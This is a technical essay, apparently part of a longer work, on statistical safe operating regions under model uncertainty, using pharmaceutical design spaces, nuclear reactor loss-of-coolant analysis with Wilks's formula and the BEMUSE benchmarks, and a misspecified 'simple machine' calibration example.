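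Chiplunkar and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process directly to 12 of the cultures and kept six to check it. In the peptide study, a Gaussian process approximated a known set of equations, but in this study it was the only model, and its uncertainty covered the shape of the relationship between the settings and the outcome. They calculated the feasibility probability at 16,384 combinations of temperature and osmolality, and it was at least 0.90 in up to 10% of the range. The warmest cultures tolerated the widest range of osmolality.

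This approach avoids choosing a reaction mechanism, but it assumes that yield and impurity change smoothly between the tested levels. With three temperatures, it would miss a narrow dip between two of them. The formula that Chiplunkar and colleagues print for the uncertainty of a prediction includes uncertainty about the underlying average but omits the noise in an individual culture, the kind of gap that Peterson objected to. Taken literally, their probabilities refer to the average result at a setting, and the next culture is less certain to pass. Experiments to confirm the region were still under way when they published.

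### From the laboratory to the factory

A 30-millilitre flask is much smaller than a production vessel, and regulators know that most design spaces are first developed at laboratory or pilot scale. The guideline allows a company to develop a design space at any scale, but the company has to justify its relevance to production and discuss the risks of scaling up. EMA recommends describing a design space that spans several scales in terms that do not depend on equipment size. For a product that stirring can damage, the design space could specify the shear rate, which measures how quickly neighbouring layers of liquid slide past each other. Stirrer speed would be less useful because the same speed has different effects in different tanks.

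Size can also change which equations describe the process. In a small, well-stirred flask, the ingredients mix much faster than they react, so a model can treat the liquid as having one temperature and one concentration throughout. In a large tank, an ingredient may react near the inlet before it has spread. Heat is also harder to remove. A 3,000-litre vessel with the same shape as the 30-millilitre flask would have about 1/46 as much surface per litre, so its centre could be warmer than its walls. A model of the large tank therefore needs terms for mixing and heat flow that the laboratory model could leave out.

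Drawing more parameter values does not correct for terms missing from the model. Every draw from a posterior based on flask experiments describes a perfectly mixed vessel, so the feasibility probability can be close to 1 at a setting that fails in the factory. Regulators deal with this structural error by asking for evidence from production.

The EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expect manufacturers to verify a design space by showing that conditions in it can produce a good product at commercial scale (*Questions and Answers on Design Space Verification*, 2013). A factory usually starts near its target settings, in what the agencies call the normal operating range, and at first verifies only that part of the space. If it later moves to another part, it faces "higher or unknown risks", which the agencies attribute to scale-up effects and the model's assumptions.

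The company does not have to repeat its laboratory experiments in the factory, verify the whole design space, or find the point of failure. It can verify further areas over the product's lifetime as it starts using them, with extra measurements where the risk is higher. If it can show that the design space does not depend on scale, the agencies ask for no additional steps.

A verification plan could list the settings whose effects depend on scale and that the company has not yet tested in production. It would also cover the risks to the product and whether existing controls are enough to handle them. EMA expects the plan in the application if the design space is still unverified at commercial scale. FDA expects the company to keep it at the manufacturing site for inspectors, though an overview in the application may help the review.

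If a product fails in a new part of an approved design space, EMA and FDA regard this as a possible sign of a fault in the design space or in the plan for verifying it. The company has to report any change to the boundaries. In the European Union, a product that passes but comes close to the known point of failure may also require a new process validation, a study of whether the factory gets consistent results at the new settings.

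The agencies have kept this general approach. EMA's *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025), a revision that ICH approved in October 2024, allows a company to transfer a design space to another factory if the company understands how the equipment, materials and staff there could affect the process. FDA has issued its own edition of the answers as nonbinding recommendations.

The revised answers also state that a company need not run its production-scale validation batches at the outer limits of the design space, provided that it explored the space sufficiently during development. At those limits, a probabilistic design space has its lowest feasibility probability, and a small error in the model matters most. A factory that operates near the centre may produce good batches for years without testing whether the boundary is in the right place.

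## Nuclear safety: fifty-nine runs of a reactor accident model

Engineers use computer models to calculate how hot the fuel in a nuclear power plant would get if a main coolant pipe broke, and they check the models against experiments in smaller facilities. They need models because the plant's owner cannot break the pipe to find out, whereas a drug company can make a batch near the edge of its design space and test it.

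When such a pipe breaks, the reactor loses water faster than its normal supply can replace it, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which sits inside thin metal tubes called cladding. If the cladding gets too hot, it reacts with steam, releases hydrogen and turns brittle. An emergency system must add enough water before the cladding gets that hot.

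In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* sets the specification for this system. The calculated temperature of the cladding must not exceed 2,200 °F, which is 1,204 °C or 1,477 kelvin (K). Oxidation may consume at most 17% of the cladding's thickness and release at most 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and it must stay cool for as long as the decay heat lasts. The owner must calculate accidents with pipe breaks of many sizes and in many positions, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe.

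### From pessimistic to realistic models

When the rule appeared in 1974, owners had to use the deliberately pessimistic model described in Appendix K of the Code of Federal Regulations, and they may still do so. The analyst chooses the distribution of power in the core that gives the most severe consequences, and the stage in the fuel's life that gives the hottest cladding. The assumed power may never be below the licensed level and normally has to be higher, to allow for measurement error.

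A pessimistic model gives a temperature but no probability, and its assumptions may be very unlikely to occur together. For example, if an analyst sets each of ten independent parameters so that the true value has only a 5% chance of being worse, the probability that all ten are really that bad is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The owner may still have to run the plant at lower power because of that combination.

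The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) amended the rule in 1988 to allow a realistic model as well. An analyst who uses one must compare it with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in its results, and show "a high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits. An NRC guide puts this level at 95% or more, which amounts to requiring a feasibility probability of at least 0.95. Engineers call this approach "best estimate plus uncertainty".

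The first full demonstration followed in 1989, according to a history by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2011). The analysts chose fewer than ten uncertain parameters, ran the accident model about 100 times, and fitted a polynomial to the results. They drew about 50,000 sets of parameter values and used the polynomial as a surrogate for the model to calculate the temperature for each set. The German safety organisation GRS proposed a method that needs no surrogate and sets no limit on the number of parameters. It uses a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

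### Why fifty-nine

Each run of the model uses a complete set of randomly drawn parameter values and produces one peak temperature. Nobody knows the 95th percentile of these temperatures, but by definition each run has a 0.95 probability of producing a temperature below it.

The probability that N independent runs all land below the percentile is 0.95^N. If at least one lands above it, the highest of the N temperatures is also above it, which happens with probability

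1 − 0.95^N.

The probability that the highest temperature exceeds the 95th percentile is 0.949 for 58 runs and 0.951 for 59, so 59 is the smallest number of runs that gives 95% confidence. Statisticians call the highest temperature an upper tolerance limit, and nuclear engineers call it a "95/95" value. If this value is below 1,204 °C, the plant meets the temperature limit at a reliability level of 0.95, with 95% confidence.

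The formula does not depend on the number of parameters, because each run gives one temperature, either above or below the percentile, however many parameters the analyst varies. By comparison, a grid with ten values for each of 50 parameters would need 10⁵⁰ runs, far too many to carry out. The formula also works for any temperature distribution that has no jumps.

As in any tolerance interval, the first 95 is a percentage, in this case of the plausible parameter values, and the second is a confidence level. More runs can raise the confidence as close to 100% as the owner likes, but neither number accounts for badly chosen distributions or a poor model.

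Wilks's formula also requires the runs to be a simple random sample. Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each parameter's range, makes the runs dependent on one another, so the formula doesn't apply. Crashed runs also cause a problem, because the model may crash at the same extreme parameter values that would have produced a high temperature. A cautious analyst counts a crashed run as the hottest of all, so one crash raises the requirement to 93 runs, 92 of which must finish.

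### Several outputs, and the second highest value

The number 93 comes from a variant of the method that uses the second highest temperature. This exceeds the 95th percentile only if at least two runs do, which has probability

1 − 0.95^N − N × 0.05 × 0.95^(N−1).

With 59 runs, the probability that the second highest temperature exceeds the 95th percentile is 0.80, and it first reaches 0.95 at 93 runs. To use the third highest temperature with the same 0.95 probability, the analyst needs 124 runs.

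The same numbers apply when the analyst wants limits on several outputs at once. After N runs, the sorted temperatures divide the scale into N + 1 intervals, and a new run is equally likely to land in any of them. A limit at the highest temperature leaves out the interval above it. A limit at the highest oxidation can leave out a second share of the same size, because the run with the most oxidation may not be the hottest. Limits at the highest values of two outputs can therefore leave out as much as a limit at the second highest value of one output.

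| Runs | With one output, the limit is the | Outputs that the highest values can limit together |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | highest value | 1 |
| 93 | second highest value | 2 |
| 124 | third highest value | 3 |
| 153 | fourth highest value | 4 |

An analyst who runs the model 59 times and uses the results to set limits for both temperature and oxidation may have only 80% confidence that both limits hold at once for 95% of the plausible parameter values. Dakota, a software package for such studies, supports only the run count for outputs considered one at a time.

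Fifty-nine runs are enough if the owner only wants to know whether the plant meets limits that the regulator has already fixed. A run passes if it meets every limit, and if all 59 pass, the feasibility probability is at least 0.95 with 95% confidence, however many limits there are. The larger numbers of runs are needed to bound each output separately, which shows how much margin is left.

### What the method gives up

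The highest value from 59 runs is a conservative but imprecise estimate of the 95th percentile. In nine repetitions out of ten, it lies between the 95.0th and the 99.9th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), at Idaho National Laboratory, tested the method on a normal distribution and found that the highest of 59 values overshot the true 95th percentile by 0.67 standard deviations. The overshoot fell to 0.47 for the second highest of 93 values and to 0.39 for the third highest of 124.

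The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase III Report* (2007) describes how two research institutes, CEA in France and KAERI in South Korea, measured the effect on a real accident model. Each ran its model at least 1,000 times and divided the results into separate groups of 59. The highest temperature in a group varied between groups by about 150 K in CEA's calculation and by 200 to 250 K in KAERI's. When KAERI used groups of 93 and took the second-highest temperature from each, the spread was half as large.

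More runs usually lower the calculated limit. CEA obtained 1,246 K from 100 runs and 1,225 K from 1,003 runs at the same 95/95 level. IRSN, a French nuclear safety institute, obtained 1,233 K from 59 runs and 1,186 K from 590. Porter, in *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and good fit with existing regulation. Using 150 runs keeps both advantages. The imprecision mostly disadvantages the owner, who may have to accept a lower operating limit than safety requires.

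### From a temperature to a permitted power

Engineers find an operating limit by repeating the calculation at different operating conditions. In a hypothetical example, an owner wants to raise a plant's power, so power is the operating condition d. The engineers draw 59 sets of parameter values and run the accident model with each set at four power levels.

| Power, as a share of the present level | Highest of 59 peak temperatures |
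|---|---|
| 100% | 1,110 °C |
| 105% | 1,150 °C |
| 110% | 1,190 °C |
| 115% | 1,230 °C |

The limit is 1,204 °C, so 110% is acceptable and 115% is not. By interpolation, the boundary is at about 111.7%.

Because the engineers use the same 59 sets at every power, they can work out the power at which the temperature would reach the limit for each set. If temperature always rises with power, the lowest of these 59 values is the boundary. Wilks's argument applies to this value, so the engineers can search for the boundary and still have 95% confidence that at least 95% of the plausible parameter values would allow that power.

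Drawing 59 new parameter sets after each failure until one group passed would weaken the statistical guarantee. At a power where the true feasibility probability is just below 0.95, a single group passes about 5% of the time, but at least one of ten groups passes about 39% of the time.

Imprecise temperature estimates are expensive because they leave the safe power level uncertain. In the example, the temperature rises by 8 °C for each percentage point of power, so a spread of 150 °C, like the one CEA found, corresponds to almost 19 percentage points. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports that owners around the world use these methods to license increases in the power of existing plants. If an owner's calculations do not comply with the US rule, the NRC can restrict the plant's operation.

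### Ten teams and one experiment

The OECD agency started a programme called BEMUSE in 2004 to test how well the methods work in practice. Its third phase used experiment L2-5 at LOFT, a 50-megawatt test reactor with a real nuclear core. The operators opened valves to imitate a complete break of a large pipe. The cladding temperature peaked at 1,062 K after 12.5 seconds and again at 1,077 K after 28.5 seconds. Water had completely cooled the cladding after about 65 seconds.

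Ten teams from seven countries simulated the test with five computer codes. They had to give a lower limit for the 5th percentile and an upper limit for the 95th percentile of each output, which together form an uncertainty band. Nine teams used Wilks's formula. The University of Pisa instead extrapolated its code's errors on earlier experiments to the new case. Each team chose its own uncertain parameters and their distributions.

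| Output | Measured value | Narrowest band | Widest band | Bands containing the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First peak temperature | 1,062 K | 138 K | 471 K | 9 of 10 |
| Second peak temperature | 1,077 K | 127 K | 599 K | 9 of 10 |
| Start of injection from the emergency water tanks | 16.8 s | 0.7 s | 15.5 s | 6 of 10 |
| Core completely cooled | 65.9 s | 10 s | over 78 s | 10 of 10 |

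Eight of the ten bands contained the measured cladding temperature throughout the accident, apart from a few seconds when one of the eight fell slightly below it. This is a weak test, although the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls the results "quite satisfactory". The teams simulated an old experiment whose outcome was already known, and the ten bands share a single set of measurements, so they aren't ten independent trials. A band 599 K wide is also likely to contain the measured temperature even if the model is inaccurate.

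The band from the Technical University of Catalonia missed the measured first peak by starting above it, which is an error on the cautious side. The band from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute ended below the measured second peak, so a regulator comparing its upper limit with 1,204 °C would have underestimated the real temperature. The Swiss team suspected that it had set too narrow a range for the friction between steam and water. Its code also failed to reproduce how the core dried out after the first peak.

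### Choices that the sampling leaves out

The nine teams that used Wilks's formula each varied between 13 and 64 parameters. Together they considered about 150, but only two, the decay heat and the heat transfer through a film of steam on the cladding, appeared on every list. If an analyst leaves a parameter out, it stays at its best estimate in all 59 runs, so its uncertainty adds nothing to the band.

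Two teams that used the German code ATHLET came close to a controlled comparison. GRS varied 49 parameters and obtained a band less than 300 K wide. A Czech team used 48 of them with the same distributions, added 16 more, and obtained a band more than 500 K wide. Several of the added parameters, including the fuel's thermal conductivity, clearly influenced the temperature. The teams used different versions of the code, so the extra parameters may not explain the whole difference.

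Varying more parameters did not always widen the band, however. The two South Korean teams varied only 13 and 14 parameters but got some of the widest bands, partly because one or two runs took a very different course from the rest. The teams also disagreed about the parameters' ranges. LOFT's documentation gives an uncertainty for the reactor's initial power. Most teams read it as two standard deviations, but one Czech team read it as one, which doubled the range.

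Another difference came from a mistake in the friction value for the pipe from the emergency water tanks. CEA and IRSN used the same code, and their best-estimate curves were very close until CEA corrected the mistake. IRSN left it in to avoid adjusting its model after seeing the results. An error like this shifts all the runs of a model together, so the spread between them does not reveal it.

By comparison, the shape of the distributions mattered little. When CEA replaced all its bell-shaped distributions with flat ones, the upper limit for the first peak rose by 30 K.

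The programme's later phases moved to a full-sized plant, the Zion reactor in the United States, for which there were no measurements. The organisers proposed 20 common parameters with distributions, and most of the 14 teams added their own. The teams' upper limits for the highest temperature still differed by up to 221 K. All were below the regulatory limit of 1,477 K, although two came close.

For the first peak, no temperature lay inside all 14 bands. One band from the University of Pisa ended at 1,176 K, and the band from the Russian design bureau Gidropress began at 1,212 K, so at least one of them must be wrong. For the highest temperature over the whole accident, however, all the bands shared a range of about 15 K.

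### How the field responded

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that the methods were mature enough for licensing, but acknowledged that the differences "raise concerns about the validity of the results". It pointed out that different users of pessimistic models also get different answers. This is a fair defence of realistic models against the older kind, but it doesn't make one team's 95/95 value more trustworthy.

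The agency first recommended improving the best-estimate calculation before worrying about the number of runs. It noted that an uncertainty analysis cannot make up for deficiencies in the code. The next priority was to include all the influential parameters and derive their ranges from experiments. Where analysts have to rely on expert judgement, the agency wanted them to record who the experts were and how they reached their figures. For plants close to the limit, it recommended 150 to 200 runs, with the fourth or fifth highest value as the upper bound.

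Some teams had already sampled part of the model's form. GRS chose at random between two published equations for heat transfer through the steam film, and this choice affected the temperature more than the uncertain multipliers in either equation did. Another team added a fixed correction to its upper limits to account for two phenomena that it could not express through parameters. Both steps help only with faults that the analysts already suspect.

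The Pisa method does not require the user to choose parameters, because it estimates errors by comparing the model's predictions with experiments, and those errors include every source. But it needs enough relevant experiments, and the user has to assume that errors found in small facilities also apply to a full-sized reactor. It also cannot show which part of the model caused an error.

The agency also advises analysts to test their uncertainty bands against an experiment before they run calculations for a plant, and to re-examine their parameter distributions if the measurements fall outside the bands. This test can reveal a missing parameter or a range that is too narrow, but not a band that is too wide. An analyst who widens the ranges until the band covers the data may leave a wrong equation in place.

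International guidance has moved towards realistic models. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2009 safety guide also accepts pessimistic and mixed calculations, but emphasises the "best estimate plus uncertainty" approach. It describes a probability of at least 95% as common practice and allows a separate confidence level to account for the limited number of runs.

The NRC has also reconsidered the limits themselves. Its *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new criteria based on recent research, and in 2022 the NRC received a petition to abolish the limits on temperature and oxidation. In July 2026 both limits were still in force, and owners still had to report errors in an approved model. If changes and errors together move the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C), the owner has 30 days to tell the NRC and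 propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The upper limits in the Zion exercise differed by up to eight times that threshold.

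## A machine fitted with the wrong equation

The probabilities in the drug and reactor studies depend on the model's equation being right. In *Learning about physical parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) examine a small example, which they call the simple machine, where the equation is wrong and the truth is known, so anyone can check how far off the calculation is.

The machine turns effort, x, into work, y. An engineer assumes that work is proportional to effort and fits the model y = θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency. But the real machine loses some of the effort to friction, and its output is 0.65x / (1 + x/20). The two formulas agree at very small efforts if θ is 0.65, so that is the parameter's true value. At x = 4, the machine would produce 2.60 without friction, but it actually produces 2.17.

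In *Physical Parameter Calibration*, Li and Xiong (2022) use efforts from 0.2 to 4 and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The straight line that best fits the real curve over this range has a slope of 0.566, 13% below the true efficiency.

More measurements do not help. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, fitted the line to samples of different sizes over three ranges of effort. His results imply noise of roughly 0.25 per measurement, so these data were much noisier. The table gives each posterior's mean and standard deviation.

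| Measurements | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the middle column, the true value of 0.65 is 3 standard deviations from the mean after 11 measurements and almost 7 after 91. In the first column, the estimate happened to be nearly right after 31 measurements, and further measurements moved it away from the true value. The fitted slope also depends on where the engineer measures, because the real curve flattens as effort rises.

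### A safe region that starts too early

The following safe region is a constructed extension of the example. The specification requires an output of at least 4, and the effort x is the operating condition. The posterior for θ is normal with mean 0.566 and standard deviation 0.00075, roughly what 31 evenly spaced measurements with noise of 0.01 would give.

The model predicts a pass at effort x if θ is at least 4/x, so the feasibility probability is the share of the posterior above 4/x. With θ at its best estimate of 0.566, the boundary is 4/0.566, or 7.07. A reliability level of 0.95 moves the boundary to 4/(0.566 − 1.645 × 0.00075), or 7.08. The engineer certifies every effort above that.

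The real machine doesn't produce 4 until x reaches 8.89. At 7.1 it produces 3.41, which is 15% too little, and it fails at every effort between the two boundaries. Yet the calculated feasibility probability at x = 8 is so close to 1 that its decimal expansion starts with more than a thousand nines.

Learning the true efficiency would make the region worse. With θ = 0.65, the straight line reaches 4 at x = 6.15, where the real machine produces only 3.06. The slope of 0.566 understates the true efficiency, but this makes up for part of the friction that the equation leaves out.

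Inside the range of the data, adjusting the parameters makes up for most of the error in the equation. If the specification required an output of only 2, the fitted line would put the boundary at 3.53, close to the true boundary of 3.64. Kusumo and colleagues rely on this kind of compensation when they define a probabilistic design space. They assume either that the model's structure is correct or that uncertainty in the parameters can represent any error in it. For the simple machine, the second assumption is nearly true up to x = 4 but badly wrong at x = 7.

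### Where the posterior settles

When the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of a slope's weight in the posterior is, apart from the prior and a constant,

−Σ (yᵢ − θxᵢ)² / (2σ²),

where the sum runs over the measurements. Each measurement adds another squared gap, so the slope with the smallest average squared gap pulls ahead of the others exponentially fast. With 31 measurements and a noise of 0.01, typical data favour the best-fitting slope over 0.65 by a factor of more than e^6,000. An engineer who knew beforehand that 0.65 was much the likelier value would still end up near 0.566.

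*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a general version of this result. When no parameter value is correct, the posterior concentrates near the values that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution for the data is from the true one. For normal noise of a fixed size, these values minimise the average squared gap between the two curves. The average covers only the efforts at which the engineer measured, so an error at x = 7 does not affect it.

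The width of the posterior can be wrong as well. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that when the model is wrong, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution in many problems, but its intervals are not valid confidence intervals. An interval that contains 95% of the posterior may contain the best-fitting value in far fewer than 95% of repeated experiments.

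A constructed variation on the machine shows why. Suppose the engineer takes 31 measurements at random efforts between 0.2 and 4, instead of spacing them evenly, and knows that the noise is 0.01. A sample with many high efforts gives a lower slope than a sample with many low ones, so the estimate varies between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.0039. The posterior accounts only for the noise, so its standard deviation is about 0.00076. Its 95% interval contains the best-fitting slope of 0.566 only about 30% of the time and almost never contains 0.65.

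*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that intervals from a wrong model can be too cautious as well as overconfident, depending on the true distribution of the data. If the engineer had spaced the efforts evenly but assumed a noise of 0.05, the interval would have been five times wider than necessary.

Statisticians would like to correct these widths. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) calls an interval well calibrated if, with enough data, it contains the best-fitting parameter value as often as stated. Better calibration would help, but the safe region would still be wrong, because even a perfectly calibrated interval around 0.566 puts the boundary near 7.1.

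### Errors that the data reveal

An engineer with precise measurements can discover that the line is wrong before leaving the laboratory by running a posterior predictive check. The computer draws a slope from the posterior, simulates measurements at the same efforts, and compares them with the real ones. If the real measurements look unlike the simulated ones, something in the model is wrong.

For the 31 evenly spaced measurements with a noise of 0.01, the squared gaps between the data and the line, in units of the noise variance, add up to about 31 for simulated data and about 730 for real data. The real output is above the line for efforts below about 3 and under it for higher efforts, a pattern that random noise would not produce.

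When the noise is 0.25, the same curvature adds only about 1 to a total that varies by 8 from sample to sample, so the check almost certainly passes. O'Hagan notes that even this simple example needs a lot of data to show any curvature. The check may therefore pass only because the measurements were too noisy to reveal the error.

The safe region lies beyond the data, so a stricter check tests how well the model extrapolates. The engineer can hide the measurements at the highest efforts, fit the line to the rest, and predict the hidden values. With plenty of data up to x = 2, the slope is about 0.605 and the line predicts 2.42 at x = 4. The machine produces 2.17, so the prediction is 0.25 too high, while the line fitted to the full range is off by only 0.10 there.

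Such a check cannot detect a change in behaviour that begins after the last measurement. O'Hagan's other example is an object in a hot medium that cools, so the object warms and then cools again. The model uses the wrong formula for the cooling. The true temperature peaks at 12.17 units at time 2.24. Fitted to 91 measurements up to time 1, when the temperature is still rising, the model predicts a peak of 19.42 (standard deviation 1.55) at about time 5.

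When the model is fitted to measurements from time 0.4 to 4, which include the peak, it predicts a peak temperature of 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08. This is four standard deviations too low. If the object had to stay below 12.0, a limit added here for illustration, the model would give a feasibility probability of about 0.97. The object would then pass at a reliability level of 0.95, even though its actual temperature exceeds the limit.

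### A missing variable

If a model includes the effort but has the wrong curve for it, enough precise measurements over a wide enough range of effort will reveal the error. But if the model leaves out a variable that stayed constant during the experiments, the data will not reveal the error, however precise they are.

In a constructed example, the engineer takes every measurement at 20 °C and uses the correct formula for that temperature, 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x), so her predictive checks pass. But in a cold hall the lubricant thickens and the output becomes 0.65x / (1 + 0.10x). The machine then needs an effort of 16 to produce 4, and at x = 9.1, well inside her region, it produces only 3.1.

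If the temperature had varied unrecorded during the experiments, repeated measurements at the same effort would have differed by more than the instruments' error. She could have inferred from this that something was missing, but not what. An analyst who treats the larger scatter as noise gets a wider posterior, but the model still cannot predict which days are cold.

### Raising the reliability level

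Kusumo and colleagues suggest that practitioners who doubt a model's structure choose a higher reliability level. This requires no extra computation, but for the simple machine with precise data, raising the level from 0.95 to 0.999 only moves the boundary from 7.08 to 7.10. To move it to 8.89, the engineer would have to guard against a slope of 0.45, which is 155 standard deviations below the mean.

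A higher level works better when data are scarce, because a wide posterior may also cover the structural error by chance. The next table is another constructed extension, based on normal approximations to the posteriors that O'Hagan obtained from rough measurements between 0.1 and 4. The output must again be at least 4.

| Measurements | Boundary at 0.95 | Boundary at 0.999 | True boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
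| 11 | 7.78 | 8.47 | 8.89 |
| 31 | 7.38 | 7.73 | 8.89 |
| 91 | 7.26 | 7.49 | 8.89 |
| Unlimited | 7.08 | 7.08 | 8.89 |

With 11 measurements, a level of 0.99994 would have put the boundary in the right place, but with 91 the engineer would need to allow a failure probability of only about 10⁻²³. She cannot tell from the data which level is high enough, and the safety margin shrinks as she takes more measurements, even though they should make the region more trustworthy.

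### Averaging over several equations

The other remedy that Kusumo and colleagues mention is to consider several candidate models at once. In Bayesian model averaging, each equation k gets a weight w_k proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data, averaged over its prior for the parameters. The feasibility probability becomes

P(d) = Σ w_k P_k(d),

where P_k(d) is the feasibility probability under equation k. An analyst who already suspects a particular alternative can include it this way, much as the German reactor analysts sampled between two published heat-transfer equations.

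The outcome depends on which equations are on the list. In this constructed test, the engineer has the 31 precise measurements and pairs the straight line with one alternative at a time. Each time, practically all the weight shifts to the alternative.

| Alternative to the line | Region at reliability level 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Power law, y = a·x^b | Starts at about 7.9 |
| Parabola, y = ax − bx² | Empty |
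| Levelling curve, y = ax/(1 + bx) | Starts at about 9.1 |

The method works very well with the levelling curve, which has the same form as the real machine, and finds a safe boundary at more than twice the highest measured effort. The power law fits the data much better than the line does, so it dominates the average of the two, but its safe region begins where the machine produces only 3.7. When every candidate is wrong, averaging can put nearly all the weight on the least bad one and give a result with full confidence.

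The parabola peaks at about 4.06, near x = 12.7. This is barely above the limit, so its feasibility probability never rises above about 0.7. Over the measured range, though, the best parabola and the real curve differ by only about 0.002 on average, a fifth of the noise, so the data are not enough to tell them apart.

If the engineer includes both equations and each keeps about half the weight, the average probability stays below 0.95 everywhere and she certifies nothing. This is the right result for someone who has measured only up to 4 and doesn't know how friction behaves at higher efforts. Averaging works best when several equations fit the data equally well but disagree outside the measured range, because the averaged probability then reflects their disagreement. But someone has to think of those equations first, and averaging equations that depend only on x doesn't correct for leaving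 out temperature.

### Adding a discrepancy term

An engineer who cannot list the alternatives can instead add an unknown function to the model. Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), gave statisticians a standard method for fitting a simulator to observations, and it includes such a function. For the simple machine, the measurements become

y = θx + δ(x) + noise,

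where δ(x), the discrepancy, is the gap between the real machine and the line. The method describes δ with a Gaussian process, the kind of flexible statistical curve that the peptide researchers used as a surrogate, and estimates it together with θ.

O'Hagan reports that this makes the posterior for θ much broader, and that more data no longer make it worse. At x = 1.5, inside the measured range, predictions are good and improve with more data. But the estimate of θ is still inaccurate. In Li and Xiong's comparison, it averages 0.535 with 31 measurements and 0.533 with 61, farther from the true value of 0.65 than the plain fit's estimate.

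The data determine only the sum θx + δ(x), so for any slope θ, some discrepancy δ(x) makes the sum match the real curve. A slope of 0.65 with a discrepancy that falls below zero fits exactly as well as a slope of 0.535 with a discrepancy that rises and then falls. Even unlimited measurements, which would reveal the whole curve up to x = 4, would not separate its two parts.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan conclude that they recover the true parameter only with realistic prior information about the discrepancy δ. An engineer might know that friction is negligible at very low effort and can only reduce the output. O'Hagan expresses this by setting δ and its slope to zero at x = 0 and making the slope negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. With such information, the estimates in Li and Xiong's comparison rise to 0.641 and 0.638.

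Li and Xiong propose a method that needs less detailed knowledge and fixes the average discrepancy over a chosen range of efforts. Setting the average to zero over the whole range from 0.2 to 4 gives an estimate of 0.574. Setting it to zero only up to x = 1, where friction matters little, improves the estimate to 0.629. The right nonzero average recovers exactly 0.650, but finding that average requires knowing the answer beforehand.

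Stating a safe region also requires estimating the discrepancy beyond the data, where the Gaussian process has no observations to constrain it. The expected discrepancy gradually returns to zero there, so the prediction returns to the straight line. In a constructed example with a slope of 0.535, that line reaches 4 at x = 7.48, which is still too early.

The error bars on the prediction might be wide enough to allow for the line's inaccuracy. At the true boundary of 8.89, the line predicts 4.76 and the machine produces 4.00. For a reliability level of 0.95 to exclude efforts just below 8.89, the prediction needs a standard deviation of at least 0.46. Within the measured range, the machine's output differs from the line by at most about 0.11, so an engineer who estimates the discrepancy from the data will probably make the error bars too narrow. O'Hagan found that the prediction was still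 acceptable at x = 6 and got worse at higher efforts.

Recent work confirms that a discrepancy term helps when estimating parameters. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) fits one example with and without the term and finds that including it broadens the posterior and prevents overconfidence about the parameter g. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) compares the method with fitting that only minimises the distance to the data, which pushes all of the model's error into the parameters. In its small example, the discrepancy term keeps the posterior close to the true value, but the example assumes a high correlation, which may be optimistic in practice according to the paper.

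Both examples are about recovering parameters, which is easier to check than predicting outside the data. Li and Xiong write that all the popular methods predict well within the range of the observations and poorly outside it.

### Guarding against the worst distribution

Engineers can also stop trusting the posterior itself. In a distributionally robust calculation, they choose a set Q of probability distributions around the posterior and accept a condition only if it passes under the worst of them:

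the minimum, over all q in Q, of the probability under q that G(d, θ) ≤ 0 is at least α.

They only have to know roughly how far off the posterior is, not in which direction. Much then depends on how they measure the distance between distributions.

One common measure of the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If Q contains every distribution within 0.04 of the posterior, the worst one lowers each feasibility probability by up to 0.04. Requiring a probability of 0.95 in the worst case is then the same as keeping the original posterior and raising the reliability level to 0.99. For the simple machine with precise data, this moves the boundary to 7.09.

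The Wasserstein distance works better because it measures how far probability has to move. Moving 5% of the posterior from a slope of 0.566 to 0.45 gives a distance of 0.05 × 0.116 = 0.0058. If Q contains every distribution within this small distance of the posterior, it covers an error of 155 standard deviations. The worst distribution in Q then gives a failure probability of at least 5% at every effort below 8.89, so the certified region starts in the right place.

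But the boundary is very sensitive to this distance. In the same constructed example, a distance of 0.003 puts the boundary at 7.9, which is unsafe, and a distance of 0.01 puts it at 10.9, which wastes two units of usable effort. The engineer cannot choose the distance from the scatter of her measurements, because scatter measures sampling error. Sampling error shrinks as data accumulate, but the structural error does not.

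The right distance also changes with the condition. To match the real output, the line needs a slope of 0.45 at x = 8.89 but only 0.325 at x = 20. A distance that is adequate near the boundary may therefore be too small for a specification that requires a much higher output. The distance has to come from experience with similar machines or from tests outside the original range, such as the one with the hidden measurements.

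### Running the machine near the boundary

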